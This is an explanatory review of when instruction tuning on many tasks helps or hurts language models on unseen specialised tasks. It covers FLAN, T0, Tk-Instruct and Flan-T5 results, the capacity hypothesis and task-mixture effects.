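# When instruction tuning on many tasks helps or hurts on unseen specialised tasks

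## What are instruction tuning, unseen tasks and negative transfer?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out tasks that a user describes in words. Developers take a model that has learned only to predict text and train it further on many tasks at once, each written as an instruction with the desired answer. They hope the model will also manage unseen tasks, meaning tasks outside this collection, and it often does. On some specialised tasks, though, the tuned model scores lower than the original model, or lower than a model tuned the same way on fewer tasks. Researchers call this loss negative transfer. Whether it has occurred depends on which tasks count as unseen and which model is used for comparison.

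### What a base model does

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. The training text is mostly web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers and computer code, and is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a high probability to each actual next token given the tokens before it. A user writes a prompt, and the model continues it.

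This objective does not favour a correct answer over a plausible one. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that textbooks deliberately include wrong answers to explain common mistakes. A base model given a multiple-choice question may therefore produce a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. A scoring program that reads only the option letter counts this as an error, even though it is a good continuation of a textbook.

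Chan and colleagues also tested 13 open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 7,600 pairs of short arguments. The two arguments in each pair started from the same conditional, such as "if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner". One added that Ann had lunch, which implies that Sam made dinner. The other added that Sam made dinner, which implies nothing about whether Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed both arguments with whichever clause the prompt had not yet repeated, so their conclusion was valid in the first argument and invalid in the second. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that base models follow verbal patterns without regard to validity. They did not test tuned models, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning removes this behaviour.

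Zero-shot testing gives a model only an instruction or question, while few-shot testing adds a handful of solved examples to the prompt. Both are forms of in-context learning, in which the model does the task from what is in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Solved examples often help a base model a great deal. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) report results for a base model of 137 billion parameters translating French into English. It scored 7.2 zero-shot and 34.7 with five examples on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs to 100. The model evidently already had much of the ability to translate, but did not show it without examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggest this may be because prompts without examples look unlike the text such models are trained on.

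### Instruction tuning, step by step

Instruction tuning is further supervised training of a base model on many tasks, written as instructions with their desired answers. A tuned model is the result. Wei and colleagues at Google Research built a tuned model called FLAN with no later training stage, which makes it a simple example of the procedure.

They collected 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and question answering, and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, each wording the task differently. Up to three of the ten reversed the task. For example, if a dataset labels film reviews as positive or negative, a reversed template asks for a review instead. When a task had a fixed set of answers, they listed the options at the end of the prompt.

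Wei and colleagues then mixed the datasets. Datasets differ enormously in size, and sampling strictly in proportion to size would let the largest dominate. They kept at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and sampled in proportion to size, but gave no extra weight for examples beyond 3,000. A dataset of 30,000 examples was therefore sampled as often as one of 3,000, and three times as often as one of 1,000. The set of tasks, with the share given to each, is called the task mixture.

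Finally, they trained the model on the mixture for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about a quarter of a billion tokens in total. That is roughly one ten-thousandth the size of the base model's pretraining corpus. As Chan and colleagues describe it, this kind of training usually trains the model to predict only the answer, not the instruction and input it reads.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, write the objective as an average over tasks and, within each task, over examples. With the usual loss filled in, training looks for the weights that minimise

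$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{k \sim P}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in S_k} \big( -\log p_\theta(y \mid r_k, x) \big) \Big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $k$ indexes the tasks, and $P$ is the distribution from which training draws tasks, so it gives each task's share of the mixture. The training set $S_k$ for task $k$ contains inputs $x$ with their desired answers $y$, and $r_k$ is the task's instruction. The model assigns probability $p_\theta(y \mid r_k, x)$ to the desired answer given the instruction and the input, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The quantity being averaged is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. For a single-token answer, it is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. For a longer answer, the values for the successive tokens add up.

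The formula contains no term for tasks outside the mixture, so performance on them is a by-product of fitting the tasks inside it. Mueller and colleagues stress this gap between what training minimises and what its designers want. All the tasks also share one set of weights, so a change that improves one task can damage another. Mueller and colleagues call this interference between tasks.

### What counts as an unseen task

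Instruction-tuned models are supposed to handle new tasks, so testing them requires a rule for what counts as new. Wei and colleagues used a strict rule. To test FLAN on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they removed every entailment dataset from the mixture before tuning the base model on the remaining clusters. For this test they also removed the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same is so close to judging whether one follows from the other. This method requires a separate tuned model for each cluster under test.

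Some earlier work used a weaker rule, which removes only the test dataset from training. Under that rule, a model can train on several entailment datasets and then be tested on another as "unseen", even though it has trained on thousands of examples of the same kind of judgement. In the sense that matters for negative transfer, a task is unseen only if the task mixture included no dataset of the same type.

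Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, compared stricter and looser rules for what counts as an unseen task. They derived 61 tasks from instructions that researchers had written for paid annotators, and tuned BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on these tasks alone. When they held out a single task, writing questions from the science dataset QASC, the tuned model scored 56 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. It scored 51 when they held out all QASC tasks, and 17 when they held out all question-writing tasks from any dataset. The test questions differ between the three conditions, so the drop from 56 to 17 doesn't measure the exact effect of a stricter rule. Mishra and colleagues attribute the low score to the greater distance between training and test tasks, which probably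 explains at least part of it.

Even the strict rule requires somebody to decide which datasets belong together, and Wei and colleagues concede that their clusters are partly a matter of judgement. The rule also applies only to tuning. A base model may already have read entailment exercises on the web, so an "unseen" task is not necessarily new to it.

A specialised task is one whose subject, format or goal is rare in general task mixtures, such as calculating a clinical risk score or forecasting a series of numbers. Such a task is often unseen without anyone having removed it, and the mixture may contain few similar tasks or none. An unseen task need not be specialised, however. Entailment is unseen if the experimenter removes it, but many similar tasks stay in the mixture.

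### Two senses of negative transfer

Transfer is the tuned model's score on a task minus the score of some reference model on the same task:

$$\text{transfer} = \text{score of the tuned model} - \text{score of the reference model}$$

If the result is below zero, the transfer is negative, meaning that training on other tasks has made the model worse at this one. The sign depends on which model is the reference. The two natural choices are the base model and a model tuned on fewer tasks.

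Whether transfer is positive or negative can depend on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose the task is to read a tide table and name the hour of high water, and no tuning task resembles it. The base model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly. A copy tuned on 20 tasks gets 55 right because it has learned to answer the question instead of continuing the table. Another copy, tuned on those 20 tasks and 180 more, gets 45 right, perhaps because many of the added tasks reward answers copied word for word from a passage. The 200-task copy shows a transfer of +15 compared with the base model, but −10 compared with the 20-task copy. In this example, instruction tuning helps on tide tables, but adding the extra 180 tasks hurts.

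Someone choosing between a base model and its tuned version needs the first figure, and someone designing a task mixture needs the second. The second is harder to measure cleanly because, if both copies train for the same number of steps, the one with 200 tasks sees fewer examples of each. A lower score might come from that rather than from the content of the added tasks.

Whether instruction tuning helps also depends on whether the model is tested through prompts alone or after further training. Mueller and colleagues used instruction tuning alone to train a T5-family model on 619 tasks, then tested it on 93 tasks from held-out categories. With examples in the prompt, the tuned model did the new tasks much better than the base model. But when they trained both models a little further on each new task, with up to 40 examples, the base model adapted faster and reached higher scores.

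Mueller and colleagues put the loss down to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later training. The term names a possible cause, whereas negative transfer is just a difference between two scores. A tuned model might do worse on a task because the skill has gone, or because it now answers in the wrong form. A common way to look for forgetting directly is to check whether the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, do this with web pages that they kept out of training, and they also sketch why forgetting happens. Let $J_T$ be the loss on the tuning data and $J_P$ the loss on the original text. Training moves the weights a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that lowers $J_T$ fastest. To a first approximation this step changes the other loss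 by

$$-\eta \, \langle \nabla J_P, \nabla J_T \rangle$$

where $\nabla$ marks the direction in which a loss rises most steeply and the angle brackets measure how far two directions agree. If they agree, one step lowers both losses. If they conflict, progress on the tuning data makes the model worse at the original text. The same algebra holds with the loss on an unseen task in place of $J_P$, which gives a rough picture of how negative transfer can arise at all.

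### What recent models add

Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. FLAN went through one stage of it, but most models now in use go through several. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, now done in a chat template, which wraps the user's and the assistant's turns in special markers. Preference tuning follows, using prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

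The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, went through all of these stages (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). *Rufus-Air* (2026), a more recent open recipe, has eight stages: supervised tuning; reinforcement learning for reasoning, for coding and for following instructions; three stages that add tool use; and reinforcement learning from human feedback. If such a model does worse than its base model on some task, any of the stages could be responsible. The loss is evidence about post-training as a whole, but it is evidence about instruction tuning only if someone has tested the model between stages. This is possible with Olmo 3 because its developers released the intermediate versions. Comparing them still requires care because, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the instruction-tuning stage of the Instruct version started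 from a model already tuned on reasoning traces, not from the base model.

Base models have changed too. Many developers now add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, using a smaller and more specialised body of text. Liu and colleagues note that this text often includes data in instruction format. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) described mixing such data into pretraining as already "becoming common". *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that midtraining runs to hundreds of billions of tokens for some recent coding models. The midtraining set for *EngGPT2* (2026) was built from public post-training datasets, already formatted with the project's chat template.

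Ettinger and colleagues measured what this does to a base model by running midtraining with and without instruction data and reasoning traces, holding the total number of tokens constant. The model trained with them scored higher on every group of base-model tests, averaging 50.7 against 48.8, with the largest gain in mathematics. Because both kinds of data were added together, it is unknown how much of the gain came from the instruction data alone. Liu and colleagues, working with models of at most one billion parameters, found that FLAN data in midtraining made almost no difference to later fine-tuning. Still, a base model midtrained on instruction data has already had some instruction tuning, unlike the one Wei and colleagues started with, so comparing it with its tuned version measures the effect of additional tuning.

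The chat template can distort scores by itself. When Ettinger and colleagues left its special markers in the midtraining data, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 per cent to zero. The model had begun to output the markers, so the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, accuracy was 46 per cent. Researchers also disagree about how to test base models fairly. Wei and colleagues judged their base model unsuited to natural instructions, so they gave it the prompts written for GPT-3, an earlier base model.

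Some base models have also seen the test items during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out 96 per cent of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, with their reference solutions, although none of that text was in the prompt. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base the figure was 9 per cent. Counting every recited item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85 to 69. That is a strict correction, since the model could perhaps have solved some of those items without recalling them. But if recall raises a base model's score, and later training or a new prompt format disrupts that recall, the tuned model will seem to have lost an ability that the base model never had.

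One remedy is to give every model the same training on a task before testing it, so that differences in earlier exposure matter less. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that when this training is supervised, the same base model can get substantially different scores on reasoning tasks depending on the training data.

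## What did the first large experiments find on unseen tasks?

Researchers published the first large tests of instruction tuning in 2021 and 2022. They tuned their models on task mixtures alone, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so a difference between a tuned model and its base is evidence about instruction tuning itself. They found large gains on most unseen tasks but also the first losses, and they disagreed about whether small models gain at all.

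### FLAN and its base model

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN, their tuned model with 137 billion parameters, only on task clusters left out of tuning. In their main comparison, zero-shot FLAN scored higher than zero-shot GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets, and higher than few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts, they used the prompt template that had scored best on a separate development set.

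FLAN and GPT-3 differ in pretraining as well as tuning, so a win over GPT-3 is weak evidence of transfer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, FLAN scored 80.2 and beat GPT-3 by a large margin. FLAN's base model had already scored 81.0, so tuning did not produce the advantage over GPT-3 on this dataset.

The appendix to the FLAN paper also has scores for the base model, both zero-shot and with up to ten solved examples. The selection below shows accuracy for the first four rows, the share of answers that match exactly for TriviaQA, BLEU for translation, and word overlap with a reference text (ROUGE-1) for WebNLG. FLAN's scores are averages over several templates.

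| Unseen task | Base, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (ANLI R1) | 39.6 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 44.2 |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 76.9 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 94.8 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 53.7 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 38.0 |
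| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 20.5 |
| Describing structured data (WebNLG) | 13.9 | 50.6 | 68.3 | 68.5 |

In the zero-shot setting, FLAN beats the base model in every row, often by a very large margin. When the prompt includes solved examples, FLAN's lead stays large on IMDB but nearly disappears on TriviaQA and WebNLG, and the base model is ahead on translation into Romanian. On tasks that call for free text, then, much of the zero-shot gain probably came from FLAN being better at working out what kind of output was required, which a few examples also make clear.

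The two models also received different prompts. When Wei and colleagues gave the base model FLAN's instructions, it scored close to zero on most tasks requiring free text. Asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It was therefore fairer to give the base model GPT-3's prompts, which look more like ordinary text. But Wei and colleagues did not adapt those prompts to the base model, so better ones might have raised its scores. Each zero-shot gain also combines the effects of tuning and of changing the prompt.

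Another experiment largely avoids this problem because it fits a prompt to each model. In prompt tuning, the model's weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a short sequence of artificial vectors, here ten, placed before the input. Wei and colleagues did this for eight language-understanding tasks, again keeping each task's cluster out of FLAN's mixture. FLAN scored higher than the base model on all eight, both with 32 training examples and with the full training sets. With 32 examples, it scored 83.0 against 52.4 on the entailment dataset RTE, and 91.0 against 87.0 on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event.

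Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, later found a similar advantage when they trained the weights as well. Their Flan-T5, tuned on a much larger version of FLAN's mixture, learned new tasks faster than its base model and reached higher scores. Mueller and colleagues found the reverse for their T5-family model, but they used at most 40 training examples per task and a different mixture.

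### Tuning without the instructions

Wei and colleagues tuned two other versions of the model to check whether FLAN's gains came only from training on many tasks, and not from the instructions. They trained one on just inputs and answers, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. For the other, they put the name of the task and dataset before each input, such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French".

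The table shows average scores on four held-out clusters. The last row averages the base model's zero-shot scores on the same datasets, which come from the paper's appendix rather than its ablation.

| Tuned on | Tested with | Entailment | Reading comprehension | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
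| Inputs and answers only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Nothing (base model) | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |

Training on the same tasks with instructions produced large gains, but the version that saw only inputs and answers did no better on average than the base model. On questions answered from memory, it scored about ten points below the base model, which is negative transfer.

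The comparison is somewhat unfair to this version, since the test used instructions and its tuning data contained none. The version given dataset names in both tuning and testing did not have that disadvantage, but its average was still eight points below FLAN's. It beat FLAN only on entailment, largely because of CB, a dataset with only 56 test questions. Wei and colleagues conclude that training with instructions is crucial for unseen tasks, and the evidence supports this for a model of this size.

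### Tasks that resemble plain text completion

FLAN's first negative result was that it beat its base model on only three of seven tasks in commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). Many tests of this kind ask the model to pick the better ending for an unfinished sentence or story.

Two of those three wins were clear. FLAN scored 92.2 against 79.5 on StoryCloze, where the model chooses the ending of a short story, and 60.3 against 54.6 on DPR, a pronoun test. The third win was on COPA, at 90.6 against 90.0, a difference of less than one question in a set of 100. The losses were just as small:

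- HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short description: 56.4 against 57.0.
- Winogrande, a large pronoun test: 67.3 against 68.3.
- WSC273, a smaller pronoun test: 80.8 against 81.0.

On the two pronoun tests, changing the wording of the template moved FLAN's score by more than the gap between the models.

It is therefore more accurate to say that tuning failed to help on these tasks than that it did damage. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' similarity to pretraining. When the task is to continue a text, a base model has already had vast practice, and an instruction adds little. This explanation is plausible for HellaSwag. It fits StoryCloze less well, because choosing a story's ending also means continuing a text, yet FLAN gained almost 13 points there.

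### The loss in small models and the capacity hypothesis

The second negative result was that instruction tuning made smaller models worse on unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues tuned base models of five sizes on the same seven task clusters, about 40 tasks in all, and tested them on three held-out clusters: entailment, answering questions from memory and commonsense reasoning. Tuning substantially raised the average score at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion, the tuned models did worse than their base models.

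They suggested that capacity might explain this. A model has a limited number of weights in which to store what it learns. On this hypothesis, learning roughly 40 tasks uses up all of a small model's capacity, which leaves it worse at new tasks. A large model also uses some capacity on the tuning tasks, but it learns to follow instructions in general and has enough capacity left to apply that skill to new tasks.

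Wei and colleagues presented this as a potential explanation and did not test it. If 40 tasks fill the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, then tuning the same model on five or ten should do less harm, but they reported no such run. They also measured the effect of size with only one choice of held-out clusters, and they acknowledged that repeating the test with other choices would have been better. The scores show that these small models got worse on these tasks, but they don't establish the reason.

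### T0, a small model that gained

A model called T0 soon provided a counterexample. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) built T0 from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, and also made a 3-billion-parameter version. They tuned it on 39 datasets with about eight prompts each, then tested a single model on four unseen types of task: entailment, coreference, sentence completion and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses.

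The larger T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters, and it beat its own base model on all 11. The table gives the median accuracy over several prompts for eight of these datasets, next to the score for random guessing. The base model's scores appear to come from the 11-billion-parameter version.

| Dataset | Guessing | Base | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion |
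|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 50.0 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| CB (entailment) | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| ANLI R1 (entailment) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| COPA (completion) | 50.0 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 25.0 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.0 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |

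Sanh and colleagues conclude that tuning improves models at least down to 3 billion parameters. The scores partly support this. The 3-billion model did much better than its base on RTE, CB, COPA and StoryCloze, but was still close to guessing on the other four datasets here. These gains, with no clear loss on any task, are still very different from what happened to FLAN's small models.

T0 scored below GPT-3 on two datasets, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and FLAN had also done poorly on both. To test the idea that instructions are redundant on such tasks, Sanh and colleagues removed them from the test prompts. T0's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 33.7 to 57.9 per cent, which matched FLAN, but its accuracy on Winogrande barely changed. The low HellaSwag score therefore came mostly from the wording of the prompt. The base model might also have improved with the shorter prompt, so this result does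 not show how much tuning helped.

### Why T0 and FLAN disagree

Sanh and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. The first is that the models differ in design and pretraining. FLAN is a decoder-only model, which processes the prompt and the answer as one sequence from left to right. T0 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions and another writes the answer. T5, the model T0 is based on, was also pretrained differently, mostly by filling in missing stretches of text (masked language modelling) and then, for a shorter period, by ordinary text prediction.

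In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) pretrained models with six combinations of architecture and objective on 168 billion tokens each, then tuned them on T0's datasets and prompts. The decoder-only models had 5 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, sizes that require about the same amount of computation. On zero-shot tests, a decoder-only model pretrained to predict the next token did best before tuning, but after tuning the best results came from models that had been pretrained to fill in gaps and could use context on both sides of each input token.

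*Small Language Models are Good Too* (2024) reports a similar result for zero-shot classification. After allowing for model size, instruction tuning had a statistically significant effect in encoder-decoder models (p = 0.009) but not in decoder-only models (p = 0.67), though a high p-value doesn't show that the effect is absent. Together, the two studies make it likely that T0's encoder-decoder design helped it benefit from tuning, but they don't explain why a decoder-only model would perform worse after tuning than its own base model.

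The second explanation is that T0's prompts were more varied. Sanh and colleagues collected them from 36 contributors and encouraged creative wording. One prompt for judging whether two questions mean the same thing is written as a website administrator asking whether to merge two posts. In their experiments, more prompts per dataset improved T0's median score on most held-out datasets, whereas Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from extra templates.

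A version of T0 trained on just one prompt per dataset scored 79.2 on RTE and 93.0 on StoryCloze, far above the base model. Using more prompts therefore increased T0's gain but wasn't necessary for it. More imaginative wording could still have mattered, since the single prompts came from the same varied collection.

A third difference is how well the base models scored before instruction tuning. Sanh and colleagues gave T0's base model the same instructions as T0, and it did little better than guessing on almost every dataset, so tuning could hardly make it worse. FLAN's base model, which has 137 billion parameters, received prompts that suited it and scored 79.5 on StoryCloze, where T0's base model scored 48.9.

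T0's base model was also poor at plain completion. It scored 10.7 per cent on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. T0 scored 40.5 per cent and a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 72.5 per cent, although GPT-3 had probably seen many of the passages in training. Part of the disagreement over small models may therefore come from differences in what the base models could already do in the test's format, rather than in how much tuning taught them.

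The studies also defined unseen tasks differently. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets from FLAN's training data before testing it on entailment. Sanh and colleagues kept them in T0's training data, reasoning that a paraphrase requires each sentence to follow from the other, while entailment requires this in only one direction. By FLAN's stricter rule, entailment was not fully unseen for T0.

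### A different style of instruction

T0's large gains almost disappeared on the next big benchmark, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). It contained 1,616 tasks of 76 types, which 88 contributors helped assemble. Each task had a written definition, averaging 57 words, and examples of right and usually also wrong answers. By comparison, instructions averaged 8 words in FLAN and about 25 in T0's prompt collection.

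Tk-Instruct is the 11-billion-parameter T5 tuned on 757 tasks from outside the 12 categories held out for testing. The main test was few-shot and in English, and every model received the task's definition and two solved examples. The scores below use ROUGE-L.

| Model or method | Score on 119 unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer from one of the examples | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion (base) | 30.2 |
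| T0, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (base) | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |

InstructGPT had reinforcement learning from human preferences as well as supervised tuning, so its lead over GPT-3 is evidence about post-training as a whole. T0 and Tk-Instruct both started from T5 and had only instruction tuning, but Tk-Instruct gained 32 points over T5 while T0 gained two. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspected that T0 did badly because the prompts in its tuning data were so different in style from their own instructions.

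They did not test this suspicion on T0, but a related experiment on their own model, a 3-billion-parameter T5, makes it credible. They varied which parts of an instruction the model saw in tuning and in testing. When tested with definitions, a model tuned only on definitions scored 45.0, while one tuned only on pairs of solved examples scored 22.4. When tested with solved examples instead, the model tuned on definitions scored 36.4, against 49.3 for the one tuned on examples. All these models trained on the same tasks, so the form of the prompt alone made a large difference.

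The required answer format may also have mattered. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compares how several collections word the same COPA question about somebody setting off a bomb. The Super-NaturalInstructions version numbers the two possible effects and requires "1" or "2" as the answer. In the collection behind T0, the correct answer is the sentence "The bomb exploded." Sanh and colleagues had removed prompts that required numerical indexing.

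Their scoring method may also have hidden formatting problems, because it simply took whichever of the possible answers T0 gave the highest probability. Wang, Mishra and colleagues had the model write its own answer, so a correct choice in the wrong format could lose most of its marks. A later section covers the formatting habits that models pick up in tuning.

Tk-Instruct's advantage may also come partly from the style of its instructions. Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 separately on each of several collections and tested each model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions, which had done best on that collection's own benchmark, had the lowest zero-shot score of these three, at 35.6. The model tuned on FLAN's original mixture scored 41.4, and one tuned on an extended version of T0's collection scored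 46.1. A gain on unseen tasks may therefore depend on how closely the test's instructions resemble those used in tuning, even when the tasks themselves are new.

### Does the capacity hypothesis survive?

In 2022 Google researchers expanded FLAN's mixture to 1,836 tasks. They used it to tune T5, producing Flan-T5, and PaLM, a decoder-only model with up to 540 billion parameters, producing Flan-PaLM. If about 40 tasks can use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, a mixture of this size should badly hurt a much smaller model's performance on unseen tasks.

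Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5, from fewer than 100 million parameters (T5-Small) to 11 billion, on random subsets of the new mixture, from 8 tasks up to the full 1,836. On MMLU, which was not in the mixture, T5-Small reached its best score before the full set, but every larger model was still improving at the full set. Even T5-Base was still improving, though its roughly quarter of a billion parameters make it about a thirtieth of the size at which FLAN's models had performed worse after tuning. Longpre and colleagues infer that T5-Base may not have exhausted its capacity.

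This experiment compares tuned models with models tuned on fewer tasks, so it can't show whether the small ones beat their untuned base models. Wang, Mishra and colleagues come closer to that comparison. After tuning on 757 tasks, T5-Large, with under a billion parameters, scored 48.0 on their unseen tasks, while the untuned 11-billion-parameter version scored 30.2. The untuned model did little better than copying an example answer, which scored 28.5. Even so, a small model with no spare capacity should not have beaten it by 18 points.

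The Flan-T5 experiments show signs of limited capacity, but mainly on tasks that the models had trained on. Scores on those tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell as the mixture grew, and the larger models peaked later and fell less. This pattern would be expected if the tasks had to share a small model's limited capacity. On unseen tasks, all of the models except T5-Small kept improving.

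These results all concern T5, an encoder-decoder, while FLAN's losses occurred in decoder-only models. Iyer and colleagues tuned OPT, Meta's open family of decoder-only models, on about 1,500 tasks. At both 30 and 175 billion parameters, the tuned models outperformed their base models on four benchmarks, which included task categories left out of tuning. Wei and colleagues had tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so this result extends the known gains down to 30 billion, but not to the smaller sizes at which tuning hurt FLAN's models.

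The capacity hypothesis is hard to maintain as Wei and colleagues stated it, because much smaller models learned far more tasks and kept improving at unseen ones. A weaker version, in which a very small model eventually runs out of capacity, fits the result for T5-Small. The loss that Wei and colleagues measured at 8 billion parameters and below is still negative transfer relative to the base model, but its cause is probably some combination of model design, pretraining, prompts and the content of the training mixture, not the number of parameters alone.

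## Does adding more tuning tasks keep helping?

### What the rising curves show

The early studies found that scores on unseen tasks rose with the number of tuning tasks. Wei and colleagues held out the same three clusters as in their test of model size and tuned the base model on one of the other clusters, then two, and so on up to seven. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference, and the score was still rising at seven clusters. They added the clusters with the most tasks first, so the results don't show how much any one cluster would have helped by itself.

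Longpre and colleagues went much further, tuning T5 models on between 8 and about 1,800 tasks. MMLU scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so the gain per added task shrank quickly. Going from 800 tasks to 1,600 raised scores about as much as going from 8 to 16.

However, the number of tasks in a collection is a poor guide to what it contributes. Longpre and colleagues gave the sources of their mixture equal weight and removed them one at a time. Removing the T0 datasets that FLAN had lacked lowered the MMLU score from 47.3 to 44.7. Removing Super-NaturalInstructions lowered it only to 46.8, although by their count it supplied 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks. When they instead left out the reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, zero-shot MMLU fell from 50.3 to 41.7, while the average on tasks in the mixture stayed at 73.8. The reversed tasks used no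 new datasets, so variety in what the model has to do seems to matter more than the number of tasks.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, explain why a rising curve does not justify adding every available task. Let $z_S$ be 1 if the mixture includes task $S$ and 0 if it does not, and suppose that each task shifts the score $y$ on some unseen task by a fixed amount $\beta_S$:

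$$y = \mu + \sum_S \beta_S z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The number of tasks in the mixture is $d = \sum_S z_S$. Anyone who plots $y$ against $d$ and fits a straight line gets the slope

$$\text{slope} = \sum_S w_S \beta_S, \qquad \sum_S w_S = 1$$

If every task appears equally often at every mixture size, the weights $w_S$ are equal and the slope is the average effect of a task. Suppose five tasks add 3 points each and a sixth subtracts 9. The average effect is +1, so the curve rises, but leaving out the sixth task would improve the full mixture by 9 points.

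Siboni and Rostami found something close to this in practice. They had a language model write eight types of training examples from 110 research papers on motor control. The types included definitions, causal explanations, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Every training run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen types. They then tested the model on a type left out of that run. Their starting models had already gone through post-training, so the results concern further supervised tuning, not the first tuning of a base model.

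For Qwen3-32B, the choice of task types in the mixture explained 77 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the unseen types the study focused on, while the number of types explained only 11 per cent. For a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the figures were 75 per cent and less than 1 per cent. Adding more types also raised accuracy on some tests and lowered it on others. As the number of types grew from one to six, Qwen's accuracy on causal explanations rose from 21 to 36 per cent, but its accuracy on definitions fell from 32 to 29 per cent.

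Qwen answered 20 per cent of multi-hop questions correctly before this tuning, 22 per cent after training on all seven other types, and 34 per cent after training on four selected types. Most of the 12-point difference between the two mixtures came from dropping the critiques. One type could also help another without benefiting in return. Definitions were among the more useful training types for multi-hop questions, but adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by about two points.

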